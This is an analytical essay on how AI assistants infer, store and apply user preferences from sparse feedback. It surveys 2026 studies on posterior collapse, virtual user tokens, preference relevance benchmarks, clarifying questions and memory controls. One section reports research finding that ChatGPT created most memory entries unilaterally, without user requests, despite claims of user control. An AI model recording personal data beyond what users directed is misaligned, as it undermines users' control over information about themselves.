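Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can shrink its estimates too far. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the encoder gives every user the same z, equal to the prior, and the decoder learns to score replies without it. The penalty is then zero, and every user gets the same model. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy feedback that is hard to compress into z, and to decoders that can predict most choices from the text of the replies alone. One of their results fits the second explanation. In a toy test where users agreed on the best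 and worst of four pets but disagreed about dogs and cats, VPL predicted 99.7 per cent of choices with a small Llama model but only 75.3 per cent with a larger one.

The proposed remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), creates a mirror image of each user by reversing all of her choices. If the encoder has captured anything about her taste, the average of z should change sign for the mirror-image user while its spread stays the same. In a collapsed model, both users get the same z. SPL adds a training penalty when the averages fail to point in opposite directions or the spreads differ. The encoder also separates information that reverses with the choices from information that doesn't. The decoder learns to rely on z more when the signal about a user is strong and less when it is uncertain, which is close to what advocates of waiting want.

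Kim and Kim tested VPL and SPL on four types of user, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, following instructions or truthfulness. VPL collapsed at all three penalty weights they tried and predicted about 57 per cent of choices, no better than a model with no user variable. SPL didn't collapse and predicted about 62 per cent. With only two types of user, SPL's advantage was about one percentage point.

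The improvement is real but modest, and the model still gets nearly two choices in five wrong. The users are also artificial. GPT-4 scored every reply for each of the four qualities, and the researchers derived each user's choices from the scores for a single quality. Those choices never reflected a passing mood, so the test can't show how well SPL resists one. It does show that shrinkage can cause the opposite problem to overfitting. After a collapse, the model would treat a user like everyone else even if she had rejected a hundred lists.

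### Learning from occasional feedback

Most users seldom comment on replies, so an assistant that waits for a preference to be repeated may learn very slowly. In *COPE*, Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to help the assistant learn more from the comments it does receive. Their system gives each user ten "virtual tokens", which are rows of numbers, rather than words, at the start of the model's input. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them to represent the user's tastes.

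After each round of conversations, the system makes three kinds of update at once. It adjusts a user's tokens so that the model better predicts her written feedback. It trains the model and the tokens together to predict the score she gave. It also trains the model to write replies that get high scores, using her score where she gave one and the model's prediction where she didn't. A reply that fails to complete the task gets no reward, however well it suits her.

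Cao and colleagues tested COPE on 256 users simulated by a language model, each with a hidden profile of preferences. Each user had 51 interactions with the assistant and gave feedback after an average of a quarter, a half or three quarters of them. The final test used new tasks involving preferences that had already come up in earlier tasks. The scores are out of 10.

| Method | Feedback 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
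|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Written user profile | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Written user profile, with training | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE, with retrieval of past interactions | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

Going from about 13 comments per user to about 38 raised COPE's score by only 0.16. That is encouraging for an assistant that waits for repeated feedback, since about a dozen comments gave most of the benefit. But that is still far more than one comment, and even the best score was only a little over half the maximum.

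Normally, the third update changes the shared model but not the user's tokens. In a side experiment, the team let that update change the tokens too, and the score with 50 per cent feedback fell from 4.69 to 4.45. The researchers attribute the fall to overfitting, because the update contained no new information about the user's preferences. This is a good reason for an assistant not to treat its own guesses about a user as further evidence about her. The guesses were also only fairly good. Of 423 pairs of replies that the simulated user scored differently, the model predicted the right order for 207, the wrong order for 78, and a tie for the other 138.

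The main weakness of this evidence is that the simulated users always gave feedback that followed their hidden profiles. They were never in a bad mood and never complained about something they normally liked. A system that treated every comment as a lasting preference would have been right, so COPE's results can't show whether waiting for a preference to be repeated prevents a system from overreacting to a stray remark. A human annotator also compared 204 pairs of replies without knowing which method had produced them, but was judging which reply better suited a simulated user, based on a description of that user. The annotator preferred COPE to the trained written profile in 120 pairs, preferred the written profile in 36 and called the rest ties.

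### What other users reveal about one user

Other people's choices give a system an average to work from, and can also help it work out which features of a reply matter to anyone. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses a model in which the features are the same for all users, but each user has their own weights for them. The system has to learn both the features and the weights from people's choices.

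Suppose, to simplify, that everyone who dislikes bullets dislikes length to the same degree. When these people choose short prose over a long list, either feature could explain their choices. The system can separate the two once it also serves people who like long prose and people who like short lists. A complaint about a long bulleted answer is still ambiguous, but the system can at least consider both explanations.

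Kang measures performance by regret, the gap on each question between the reply that would suit the user best and the reply the system ranks first. If the users are diverse enough, the total regret of a simple learner that always relies on its latest estimate stays below a fixed ceiling, however long it runs. If they aren't, every learner in a broad class has a worst case in which total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. Users are diverse enough when their weights, taken together, cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change which reply is best. Weights that vary in every possible direction are sufficient for this but not necessary. Logarithmic growth is slow (the logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand), so too little diversity may do only mild harm in practice.

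The theorem assumes a fixed set of users whose tastes never change and who each have a clear favourite among the possible replies. It also concerns what a system learns in the long run. In Kang's main simulation, ten artificial users made 400,000 choices in total, about 40,000 each. Most of the regret came near the start and the total soon levelled off, as the theory predicts, but no real user will react to that many lists. Kang also acknowledges that the evidence for personalisation is mixed, since some researchers have found that models with no personal component often do as well or better.

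### When the user really has changed

Someone who has been happy with lists for a year may come to dislike them when she starts reading replies on a small phone screen. An assistant that weighs all her reactions equally will be slow to detect the change. If she accepts ten lists without complaint and then changes her mind, the ten silences, using the invented numbers from before, lower the probability that she dislikes lists to less than one in ten thousand. It then takes six complaints to bring it back above 50 per cent.

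The fault lies in assuming that tastes never change, and a developer can drop that assumption. Suppose a user who doesn't mind lists has a 5 per cent chance of coming to dislike them before each reply. During a long run of replies without complaint, the probability that the user dislikes lists settles at about 9 per cent instead of falling towards zero. One complaint raises it to 37 per cent and a second to 80 per cent. If the developer sets the chance of change too high, however, the assistant will treat every complaint made in a bad mood as a change of taste.

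Cao and colleagues tested how COPE handles change by replacing each of 128 simulated users after 51 interactions, halfway through the experiment. The new users had different preferences but inherited the old users' tokens. The personalisation score dipped slightly, recovered quickly and went on improving. In a harder version, with 64 users and entirely new topics after the swap, both personalisation and task completion fell before recovering. The results suggest that a system can recover from an outdated profile fairly quickly. But replacing one person with another is a much bigger change than one person no longer liking lists, and every comment after the swap was accurate. The experiments therefore didn't measure how often COPE would mistake a passing complaint for a lasting change.

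Waiting is also a bigger problem for some preferences than for others. With the invented numbers, someone who dislikes lists complains about 60 per cent of them, so her second complaint will come after fewer than two more lists on average. That is a short wait if the assistant writes lists every day. If her complaint is about how the assistant drafted a letter of condolence, the next occasion could be years away, and she won't want to explain herself again.

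### Users who differ from the majority

In the calculation, 20 per cent of users disliked lists. If only 2 per cent did, the posterior probability that a user dislikes them would be 0.11 after one complaint, 0.42 after two and 0.82 after three. Passing 50 per cent would then take three complaints instead of one.

The arithmetic is sound, because when few people dislike lists, most complaints about lists do come from everyone else. But the assistant's caution repeatedly burdens the same few people. Someone with several unusual preferences would have to repeat each one, while a more typical user would hardly notice the assistant waiting. This is a milder form of Gârbacea's complaint about pooled training, because the minority does eventually get its way, whereas after a posterior collapse it never would.

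Hill and colleagues' argument suggests replacing the general average with an average of similar people, which would help some of these users. But the assistant first has to decide whom a user resembles, and it can easily choose the wrong group. A prior based on British expats might well have favoured pubs and been as wrong about Mike Taylor as his chatbot was.

A less risky approach is to give more weight to remarks that are unlikely to come from a passing mood. A user with no settled dislike of lists is far less likely to say "I never want lists, whatever I ask" than "I hate these lists". If the probability of the first remark were 0.001 for users without the dislike and 0.1 for users with it, hearing it once would raise even a 2 per cent prior probability of the dislike to 67 per cent. Someone with an unusual preference could then get the assistant to follow it by stating it plainly once,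 or by answering a question from the assistant.

Counting complaints doesn't show what they were about. In the table of decisions above, two complaints were enough for the assistant to give the user her boiler instructions in prose. The calculation allowed for only two kinds of user, those who dislike lists and those who don't, and left out users who dislike them only in answers to personal questions. If both of her complaints followed questions about her career, a third like them would make the assistant more confident that she dislikes lists without showing how she wants instructions for relighting a boiler.

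## The case for working out what a remark meant

Counting a user's complaints does not show how widely they apply. People who favour interpretation therefore care more about the scope of a remark than about how often the user repeats it, and they think its wording and context often reveal that scope the first time the user makes it.

Take two users who object to the length of an email that the assistant has drafted. One types "Too long for this email" and the other types "I never read long emails". Each has complained once, so a system that only counts complaints treats them alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of users who object to a draft's length want all their emails short, while the rest object only to that draft. Someone who wants short emails in general says "Too long for this email" with probability 0.05 and "I never read long emails" with probability 0.2. For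 someone who objects only to the draft, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.01. The probability that the user wants all emails short is then

after "Too long for this email": (0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.07

after "I never read long emails": (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.90

The assistant should shorten both drafts, but only the user who never reads long emails has given it good reason to keep later ones short. Someone who favours waiting could accept all of this and still doubt that an assistant can judge such probabilities well enough from a single exchange.

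### From the request to the intent

The same reasoning applies weeks later, when the assistant has a stored preference and has to decide whether it bears on a new request. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of an intent (what the user wants from the reply), given the request and the memory:

P(intent | request, memory) = P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory) / P(request | memory)

The denominator is the same for every intent, so the assistant can drop it when comparing them:

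P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intent | memory) is the probability that a user with this stored preference wants a particular thing, before the assistant has seen the request. P(request | intent, memory) is the probability that the user would word the request this way if they wanted that thing. The rule comes from pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. A listener works out a speaker's meaning partly by considering what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.

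Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes strongly rhythmic music and asks for audio to help them sleep. A search by topic finds the stored preference, since both are about music, and the assistant may then recommend fast tracks. To apply the rule with invented numbers, suppose that this user wants rhythmic music 60 per cent of the time and calm music 40 per cent of the time. When they want rhythmic music, there is a 0.05 chance that they ask for something to sleep to, and when they want calm music the chance is 0.5. The products are

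rhythmic: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

calm: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

Dividing each by their sum, 0.23, gives probabilities of 0.13 and 0.87, so the assistant should recommend calm music. It need not delete or doubt the stored preference, because the user still likes rhythmic music and may want it for a run the next morning. An assistant that relied on repetition might need the user to reject fast tracks on several nights before it learned the same thing.

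### How well models judge when a preference applies

In January 2026, Feng and colleagues released RPEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can make this kind of judgement. Each basic item pairs a stored preference with an everyday request and is labelled Ignore, Support or Dominate. If someone asks where to eat on holiday, a habit of eating fast food on weekdays is labelled Ignore because it has no bearing on the answer. A taste for spicy food is labelled Support because the assistant could use it, but general suggestions would also be fine. Vegetarianism is labelled Dominate because the answer must respect it. PrefEval covers only preferences of this last kind.

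The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, then had GPT-4.1 expand them to 100 and write about 800 short requests. GPT-4.1 then invented preferences to fit each label. After automatic filtering and human checks, the test set had 953 items, of which 691 were Ignore, 129 Support and 133 Dominate. Two people labelled each item without seeing GPT-4.1's label. Anyone who disagreed with it then read the model's explanation, and the researchers discarded the item unless every such person accepted that they had made a mistake. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes requests that sensible people interpret differently, which are the hardest cases for this view.

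| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |

The models labelled only 6 to 38 per cent of the irrelevant preferences correctly, even though their instructions told them to decide whether and how each preference applied. Random guessing would give 33 per cent. When a request came with several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly 73 per cent of the time and the models 2 to 6 per cent.

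Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their table shows this for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, did worst of all. The pattern is clearer when the models wrote full replies instead of choosing labels. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-7B handled irrelevant preferences correctly 46 per cent of the time, while the three larger models did so only 2 to 7 per cent of the time. But Qwen2.5-7B also followed just 60 per cent of the preferences that should have dominated, compared with at least 96 per cent for the others, so it may have been less responsive to preferences of every kind. All four models were more than a year old by October 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

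Some of the mistakes were harmless. Asked what to pack for a camping trip with a dog, GPT-4.1 suggested stylish pet bowls and a small vase of flowers, because the user liked an elegant table. Others could have been dangerous. When a parent who enjoyed challenging routes asked for a family drive, GPT-4.1 proposed an unpaved gravel road and a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall. The researchers attribute such errors to language models' tendency to reuse words already in their context. In one example, a user who liked lively reunions wanted a present for a moody cat, and the stored preference made the model much more likely to use words such as "lively" and "reunion". A note about bulleted lists could affect the boiler instructions in a similar way, however clear the request is.

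RPEval's preferences are settled traits from the start, even in a version that conveys them through short dialogues. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can identify where a preference applies, but not whether it can distinguish a stable preference from a passing remark.

### Putting the rule into practice

A language model doesn't directly supply the probabilities the rule needs, so Feng and colleagues approximated them with rankings in a method called RP-Reasoner. The model ranks the possible intents by how close the actual request is to what the user would ideally have typed with each intent. It also ranks them by how plausible they are given the user's preferences. RP-Reasoner adds each intent's two ranks and chooses the intent with the lowest total, breaking ties at random.

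Adding ranks loses information that multiplying probabilities would keep. In the sleep example, rhythmic music ranks first for plausibility and second for its fit with the request, while calm music ranks the other way round. Both total three, so the method would choose between them at random, even though the rule gives calm music a probability of 87 per cent. Such ties might be less common in practice because the prompt for judging plausibility also includes the request, but this means the method counts the request twice.

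RP-Reasoner still improved the models' replies. Averaged over the four models, the share of requests for which a reply handled every preference correctly rose from 6.7 per cent with the best alternative prompt to 24 per cent, a relative gain of 258 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from requests for which every preference was irrelevant, so that the model only had to ignore the whole profile. RP-Reasoner handled 42 to 63 per cent of those requests correctly, depending on the model. It hardly helped when models had to pick out the relevant preferences from a mix of relevant and irrelevant ones, and only 1 to 4 per cent of those requests were handled correctly.

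The team also tested RP-Reasoner on failures from a large commercial assistant. The share of replies that handled every preference correctly rose from 48 to 73 per cent, and the share of individual preferences handled correctly rose from 55 to 83 per cent. The team describes this as resolving about 80 per cent of the bad cases. A simple reminder that some preferences might not apply made results much worse, with only 13 per cent of replies entirely correct. GPT-4.1 graded the replies, and its ratings of error severity closely matched those of two people. RP-Reasoner needs about twice as much computation as asking a model to reason step by step, which is a substantial burden for a service that would have to run it on every request.

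### Separating a correction into rules

An assistant could also interpret a remark before storing it. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SkillGrain, a system that learns which parts of a user's feedback to keep for later writing tasks. It first splits the feedback into separate rules. "Make this shorter. Include Paris and the Louvre" becomes one rule about length and another about places to mention. The model then predicts whether each rule would transfer to a different topic. The system adds only the transferable rules to the user's "skill", a set of instructions for future requests.

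Training rewards the model for updating the skill correctly. The model can earn one point for each of three aspects of style: length, use of the first person, and a habit of expression such as exclamation marks. It also earns

2^(−n)

points, where n is the number of details it has wrongly kept from the current request. That is 1 point if it keeps none, 0.5 if it keeps one and 0.25 if it keeps two. The reward is the total divided by four, so a single stray instruction to mention Paris lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.875. If the model changes the skill when nothing should transfer, or leaves it unchanged when something should, the reward is zero.

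One score for the whole update can't show the model which part was wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore score the content of a rule separately from the decision to keep it. If the model correctly extracts "Include Paris" but marks it as transferable, training reinforces the extraction and discourages the decision. Training also penalises the model for omitting a rule it should have kept. The model then uses the updated skill to answer another request from the same user and gets a further reward based on how well the answer fits.

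The researchers tested SkillGrain on five writing tasks with three small models. On a 100-point scale, it beat the strongest alternative by 1.61 points with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 1.13 with Qwen3-1.7B and 1.32 with Qwen3-4B. Scores fell by 1.8 to 3.0 points without the step that splits feedback into rules, and by at most 0.7 without the separate credit. When prompted to follow the same procedure without any training, two of the models did worse than with no stored instructions, and the third did only 0.22 points better. Larger models might need less training, but Wang and colleagues didn't test any.

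The feedback was simulated. A program compared each draft with five earlier texts by the same person, noted where the style differed or the content was wrong, and passed its notes to a model to put into words. Style corrections therefore always reflected the person's usual way of writing, and corrections to names or facts always applied to the current request. Outside the experiment, "make this shorter" might apply only to one email. SkillGrain's prompt marks those words as transferable, so the system would probably keep a rule against lists after the complaint about the job answer. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the rules it kept in the experiment were correct, but it mainly learned to separate style from content. It was not trained to distinguish a remark about one email, such as "Too long for this email", from a lasting preference, such as "I never read long emails".

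### What a reason adds

The user with the job question could have removed much of the doubt by explaining what was wrong with the list. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a robot that has to learn which box to pick up. If someone always prefers a large red box to a small blue one, the robot can't tell whether size or colour matters, and it may then choose a small red box over a large blue one. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the robot can learn that size matters. A thumbs-down on the job answer is ambiguous in the same way.

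Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the robot's movement into a row of numbers, φ, and the stated reason into another row, ψ. It then splits the movement into a part that lies in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

aligned part = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ

remainder = φ − aligned part

In one version of the method, training makes the aligned part account for the person's choice and pushes the remainders of the two options towards equal scores. If she had said that fourteen points were too many to weigh up, this training would attribute her choice mostly to the number of points and only slightly to the use of bullets.

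Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms. During training on a picking task, the larger cube was always red, and in the test they swapped the colours. A model trained on that task without reasons predicted the right choice 54 per cent of the time. Training on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, raised this to 60 per cent, and adding reasons raised it to 82 per cent. When only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, accuracy was still 78 per cent. With four training tasks, reasons helped less, raising accuracy from 71 to 77 per cent, perhaps because the extra variety had already helped the model separate size from colour.

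These results come from about 1,000 comparisons per task, and a program supplied the reasons, which were always true. The researchers acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or hard to obtain. People also don't always know why they dislike something. But ambiguity is greatest when there is only one remark, so a reason may help more then than after a thousand comparisons.

### When a question is worth its cost

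When a user says "I hate these lists" without giving a reason, the remark could have at least three scopes. The table shows how an assistant might weigh them, again with invented numbers.

| What she objects to | Probability before considering her words | Chance that she would say "I hate these lists" | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lists | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Lists in answers to personal questions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
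| This list only | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.31 |

None of the readings is more likely than not, but the assistant can still decide how to format the boiler instructions. It should use numbered steps, because only a dislike of all lists would favour prose, and that reading has a probability of 23 per cent. If she asks about another job, prose suits her under either of the broader readings, which together have a probability of 69 per cent. The assistant can make both decisions without settling what she meant if it stores the complaint with its context, but not if it stores only "User dislikes bulleted lists".

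The assistant could also ask whether she dislikes lists in general or only in answers like this one. To find out when a question is worthwhile, let p be the probability that the preference applies to a request, B the benefit of following it when it does, and H the harm of following it when it doesn't. Without asking, the assistant can ignore the preference, for a value of 0, or follow it, for an expected value of pB − (1 − p)H. If it asks and gets a true answer, it follows the preference only when that helps, for an expected value of pB. The difference is the value of asking:

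pB − max(0, pB − (1 − p)H) = min(pB, (1 − p)H)

The assistant should ask what a remark meant only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the inconvenience to the user. Asking has no value when the assistant is already certain. It is most valuable when p, the probability that the assistant has understood the remark correctly, is at the threshold for acting, H / (B + H), where B is the benefit of acting on a correct reading and H is the harm of acting on a wrong one.

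For another question about a job, with B and H both equal to 1, asking is worth 0.31. For the boiler, where H is 4, it is worth 0.23. The probability of an allergy after the remark about nuts was also 0.23, and missing one could be very harmful. Even so, asking is worth only 0.77 times the loss from needlessly leaving out the nuts, because the assistant can avoid the harm by leaving them out without asking. Asking would be worth more if the user had requested a pecan pie, since leaving out the nuts would then be a greater loss.

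She has to answer only once, but the answer can also guide later replies. If she will ask ten similar questions about work and the answer holds for all of them, it is about ten times as useful as it would be for one. This is a good reason to ask about scope when she complains, while the list is still in front of her.

An assistant can sometimes skip a question because a user can correct a wrong guess. If answering and correcting take the same effort, guessing takes less of her effort on average, because she has to answer every question but corrects only the wrong guesses. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding whether to ask or act. A language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a weight. It then simulates the answers to a question and estimates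 how much they would improve its next action. REVOIR asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

In a test of household task planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking a question would bring no benefit. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a language model to play the user, so these results don't show how real people respond to questions or how often they bother to correct an answer. Correction also works only if the user notices the mistake. She will notice if her boiler instructions are written as prose, but not if an old remark has removed restaurants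 from a list of suggestions.

Designers have long known that questions burden users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to Eric Horvitz's principles for systems that share control with their users, one of which recommends using dialogue to settle the most important uncertainties when the benefit justifies the burden. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an assistant with several tasks that all depend on one person's attention. The assistant can search for missing information itself to save that attention for other tasks, or carry on with other work while it waits for a reply. Even a trivial question about lists may be a nuisance if it is the sixth question that morning.

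### When to raise a memory

Interpretation matters even when a memory is accurate and its scope is clear. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One had asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion still warned against cold drinks. Another was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if they were okay, because they had been feeling low two days earlier. These users wanted the companion to give more weight to what was happening now than to what it had stored.

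Some users had also experienced overfitting. One often confided in a companion, which inferred that they wanted a listener rather than guidance. Another found that the companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. But the users didn't want companions to forget everything, and several valued small signs of a shared history. One, for example, liked being asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried.

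Guo and colleagues turned the interviews into a prompt called Reconsider. It has the model check whether a memory is still true and about the right person, whether the user permits this use of it, whether it would improve the reply, why now is the right moment, and how far the evidence extends. The model then ignores the memory, lets it shape the reply silently, mentions it or asks first. OP-Bench, a test of over-personalisation, had already prompted work on checking whether a memory is useful, but not on whether the user permits its use. The check on how far the evidence extends is the most relevant to single remarks, because a model shouldn't infer how a user likes to read from one complaint, any more than it should infer someone's personality from one bad night.

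Five models answered 80 invented scenarios, once with Reconsider and once with a short prompt, which produced 400 pairs of replies. The judge GPT-6 Pro preferred Reconsider in 36.5 per cent of the pairs and the short prompt in 21.3 per cent, a margin of 15 points. Another judge, Claude Fable 5.1, gave Reconsider a margin of 23 points. The judges often disagreed, and the results for replies written by the GPT and Claude models were inconclusive. Much of the gain may have come from Reconsider's general advice on conversation. Its margins were only about 6 and 8 points, on the two models tested, against a prompt that kept this advice but removed the instructions on memory. No human judged the replies, so it is unclear whether users would prefer Reconsider's.

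### Misreadings and unwelcome questions

A wrong interpretation can be harder to spot than a crude note. "User dislikes bulleted lists" is so broad that a reader might doubt it. "Prefers prose for personal advice" seems carefully considered, but it is just as mistaken if she only wanted fewer points. An interpretation can also be too narrow. If she really does dislike all lists and the assistant blames only the job answer, she has to complain again, which interpretation should have prevented. RPEval gives little reason to trust older models with this judgement, even when people find the answer clear.

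Asking is safer in principle, but the question itself can do harm. One user whom Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. But asking Brian Del Rosario for permission to mention his divorce would already have mentioned it. Reconsider therefore tells the model to ask without revealing the memory, but such a guarded question may not help. In one scenario, a user worried about a delayed project and a lease renewal said that "that thing" was keeping them awake. With Reconsider, Grok replied that it couldn't tell which event they meant and asked them to identify it. With the short prompt, it named both worries and asked which one they meant, and both judges preferred this reply. For the complaint about lists, this favours a question that offers likely meanings, such as "No lists at all, or just fewer points?", over a general request to explain.

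The user may also answer carelessly, or be wrong about what she will want later. In the formula for the value of asking, her answer was always true. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever way she replies. Asking before the next job question is then worth 0.11 instead of 0.31. If interrupting her takes 0.2 off that value, the assistant should ask only when she is sure of her own taste, and otherwise write the answer in prose.

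## The case for letting the user decide what is kept

The user who complained about lists is better placed than any model to say whether she meant all of them. She could settle the question herself if she could read and change what the assistant had recorded. People who favour user control think no rule for interpreting remarks is reliable enough to justify building a hidden profile of a person. They want users to be able to see, correct and delete what an assistant has stored, and to limit its use to certain tasks.

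One argument for letting users decide what is kept is that assistants can guess wrong about them, and better models would weaken that argument. But users would still have reason to want control even if assistants guessed perfectly, because people may reasonably want to know what a company's software has concluded about them, and to keep a true fact out of a conversation where they don't want it.

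### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined real ChatGPT memory entries. Eighty users, mostly from Europe and the United States, requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union law that gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated it to the researchers. Each had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. The files show each time ChatGPT called its memory tool, so the team could match every entry to the message before it. They found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of the users, or about 32 each.

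Only 84 of the messages (4 per cent) contained a request such as "remember", "save" or "forget". Dash and colleagues therefore conclude that ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries unilaterally. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) contrasts this finding with the phrase "You're in control", which appears five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory.

The true share of entries that ChatGPT created without a request is probably a little below 96 per cent, because a keyword search would miss requests such as "no lists from now on". The paper's example keywords are also all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed four requests for every one it found, the share would still be about 80 per cent.

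The entries were mostly faithful to what users had written. On average, 84 per cent of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier entries. Shared words are weak evidence, since "User likes lists" and "User hates lists" differ by only one. In a better test, GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 per cent of the time. Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others were deserved, such as the one for "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT stored after a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana". The user could have been making a playlist for a friend.

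An entry can pass this test and still overfit. The test used GPT-4o to check whether the user had said something similar, not how broadly they meant it, so "User dislikes bulleted lists" would probably count as a paraphrase of "I hate these lists".

Of the entries, 52 per cent described the user's state of mind. Among those, 73 per cent concerned desires, a category that includes preferences, and only 14 per cent concerned emotions. Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT favours lasting information over passing states. This inference has the same problem, because GPT-4o sorted the entries by their wording, and a moment's annoyance looks like a lasting preference once the assistant has written it down as "User dislikes lists".

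All of the entries come from ChatGPT's older memory, so they don't show how faithful its newer summary is.

### Rewording a message before sending it

The researchers also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that acts before the assistant can record anything. When a user writes a message, a language model predicts what memory entry the message might produce. If the entry would be sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests less personal wording. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

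Dash and colleagues tested the rewordings on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated 94 per cent of the rewordings from one version of the tool as more private than the originals, and all of those from another version. Two of the researchers judged that the answers remained as useful in 87 and 91 per cent of cases. The test didn't check what ChatGPT stored after receiving the rewordings.

In principle, the same trick works for a complaint. "Please rewrite this as prose" gets the user the same answer as "I hate these lists" and gives the assistant less to overfit to. But the tool looks for sensitive information, and a dislike of lists is hardly sensitive. If the user wants prose everywhere, the impersonal version also hides a preference she would have liked the assistant to know.

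### Memory confined to projects

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the photo and that he had mentioned being there. He also had to restart a test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because he realised it could tell from his earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay.

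Willison, a software developer, gets good results from language models by carefully controlling the text they receive. He had been content with ChatGPT's original list of memories because he could read it and delete whatever was unhelpful. In April 2025, OpenAI added a summary that went into every new chat without his permission. He worried that one silly conversation, in which he had ChatGPT pretend to be a Russian walrus, would have an outsized effect. After extracting a copy of the summary, he conceded that the model had "quite good taste" in what it kept. His main objection doesn't depend on overfitting, because even a correct fact, that he lives in Half Moon Bay, spoiled his experiment.

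He wanted memory within projects. He imagined learning woodworking from a chatbot that played an expert pangolin, with a growing history of conversations kept separate from his other work. OpenAI released this feature, called project-only memory, in August 2025.

OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that, with this setting, chats in a project can't draw on saved memories or outside conversations, and chats elsewhere can't draw on the project. Users can now apply the setting to existing projects too, which removes the project's information from memory used outside it, although this may take a few hours. But they have to choose it for each project. On most plans, a project with the default setting exchanges information with other chats, whereas Claude's projects are separate by default. ChatGPT users also can't see a list of what a project remembers, so to stop ChatGPT using one of its conversations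 they have to delete the chat or move it elsewhere.

If the user had asked about the job in a project of this kind, her complaint could not have affected the boiler instructions. But she would have had to create the project before she knew there would be feedback to confine. Projects are also organised by topic, while her preference about lists may depend on the kind of answer. Even within a careers project, her complaint could lead the assistant to write an interview-day checklist as three paragraphs of prose.

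### What each control can correct

Assistants offer several other controls, which differ in how well they deal with errors of recording, retrieval and application.

| Control | Recording errors | Retrieval errors | Application errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible list of entries | Corrects them if the user finds the entry | Only if the user deletes the entry or adds its scope | Only indirectly, through rewording |
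| Editable summary | Corrects those that the summary shows | Partly, through instructions about when to raise a topic | Only indirectly, through rewording |
| Project limits | Doesn't correct them, but confines their effects | Prevents them between projects, not within one | Prevents them only where the note is kept out |
| Temporary chat | Prevents new ones | Prevents them in that chat if it is unpersonalised | Same as for retrieval |
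| Memory switched off | Doesn't correct old ones | Prevents them while memory is off | Prevents them while memory is off |

An editable list of saved notes is the best remedy for a recording error. The user can change "User dislikes bulleted lists" to "Found a fourteen-point answer about a job too long", and the narrower note may also prevent later retrieval and application errors. Anthropic also lets users make such changes by asking Claude in a chat, without opening the settings.

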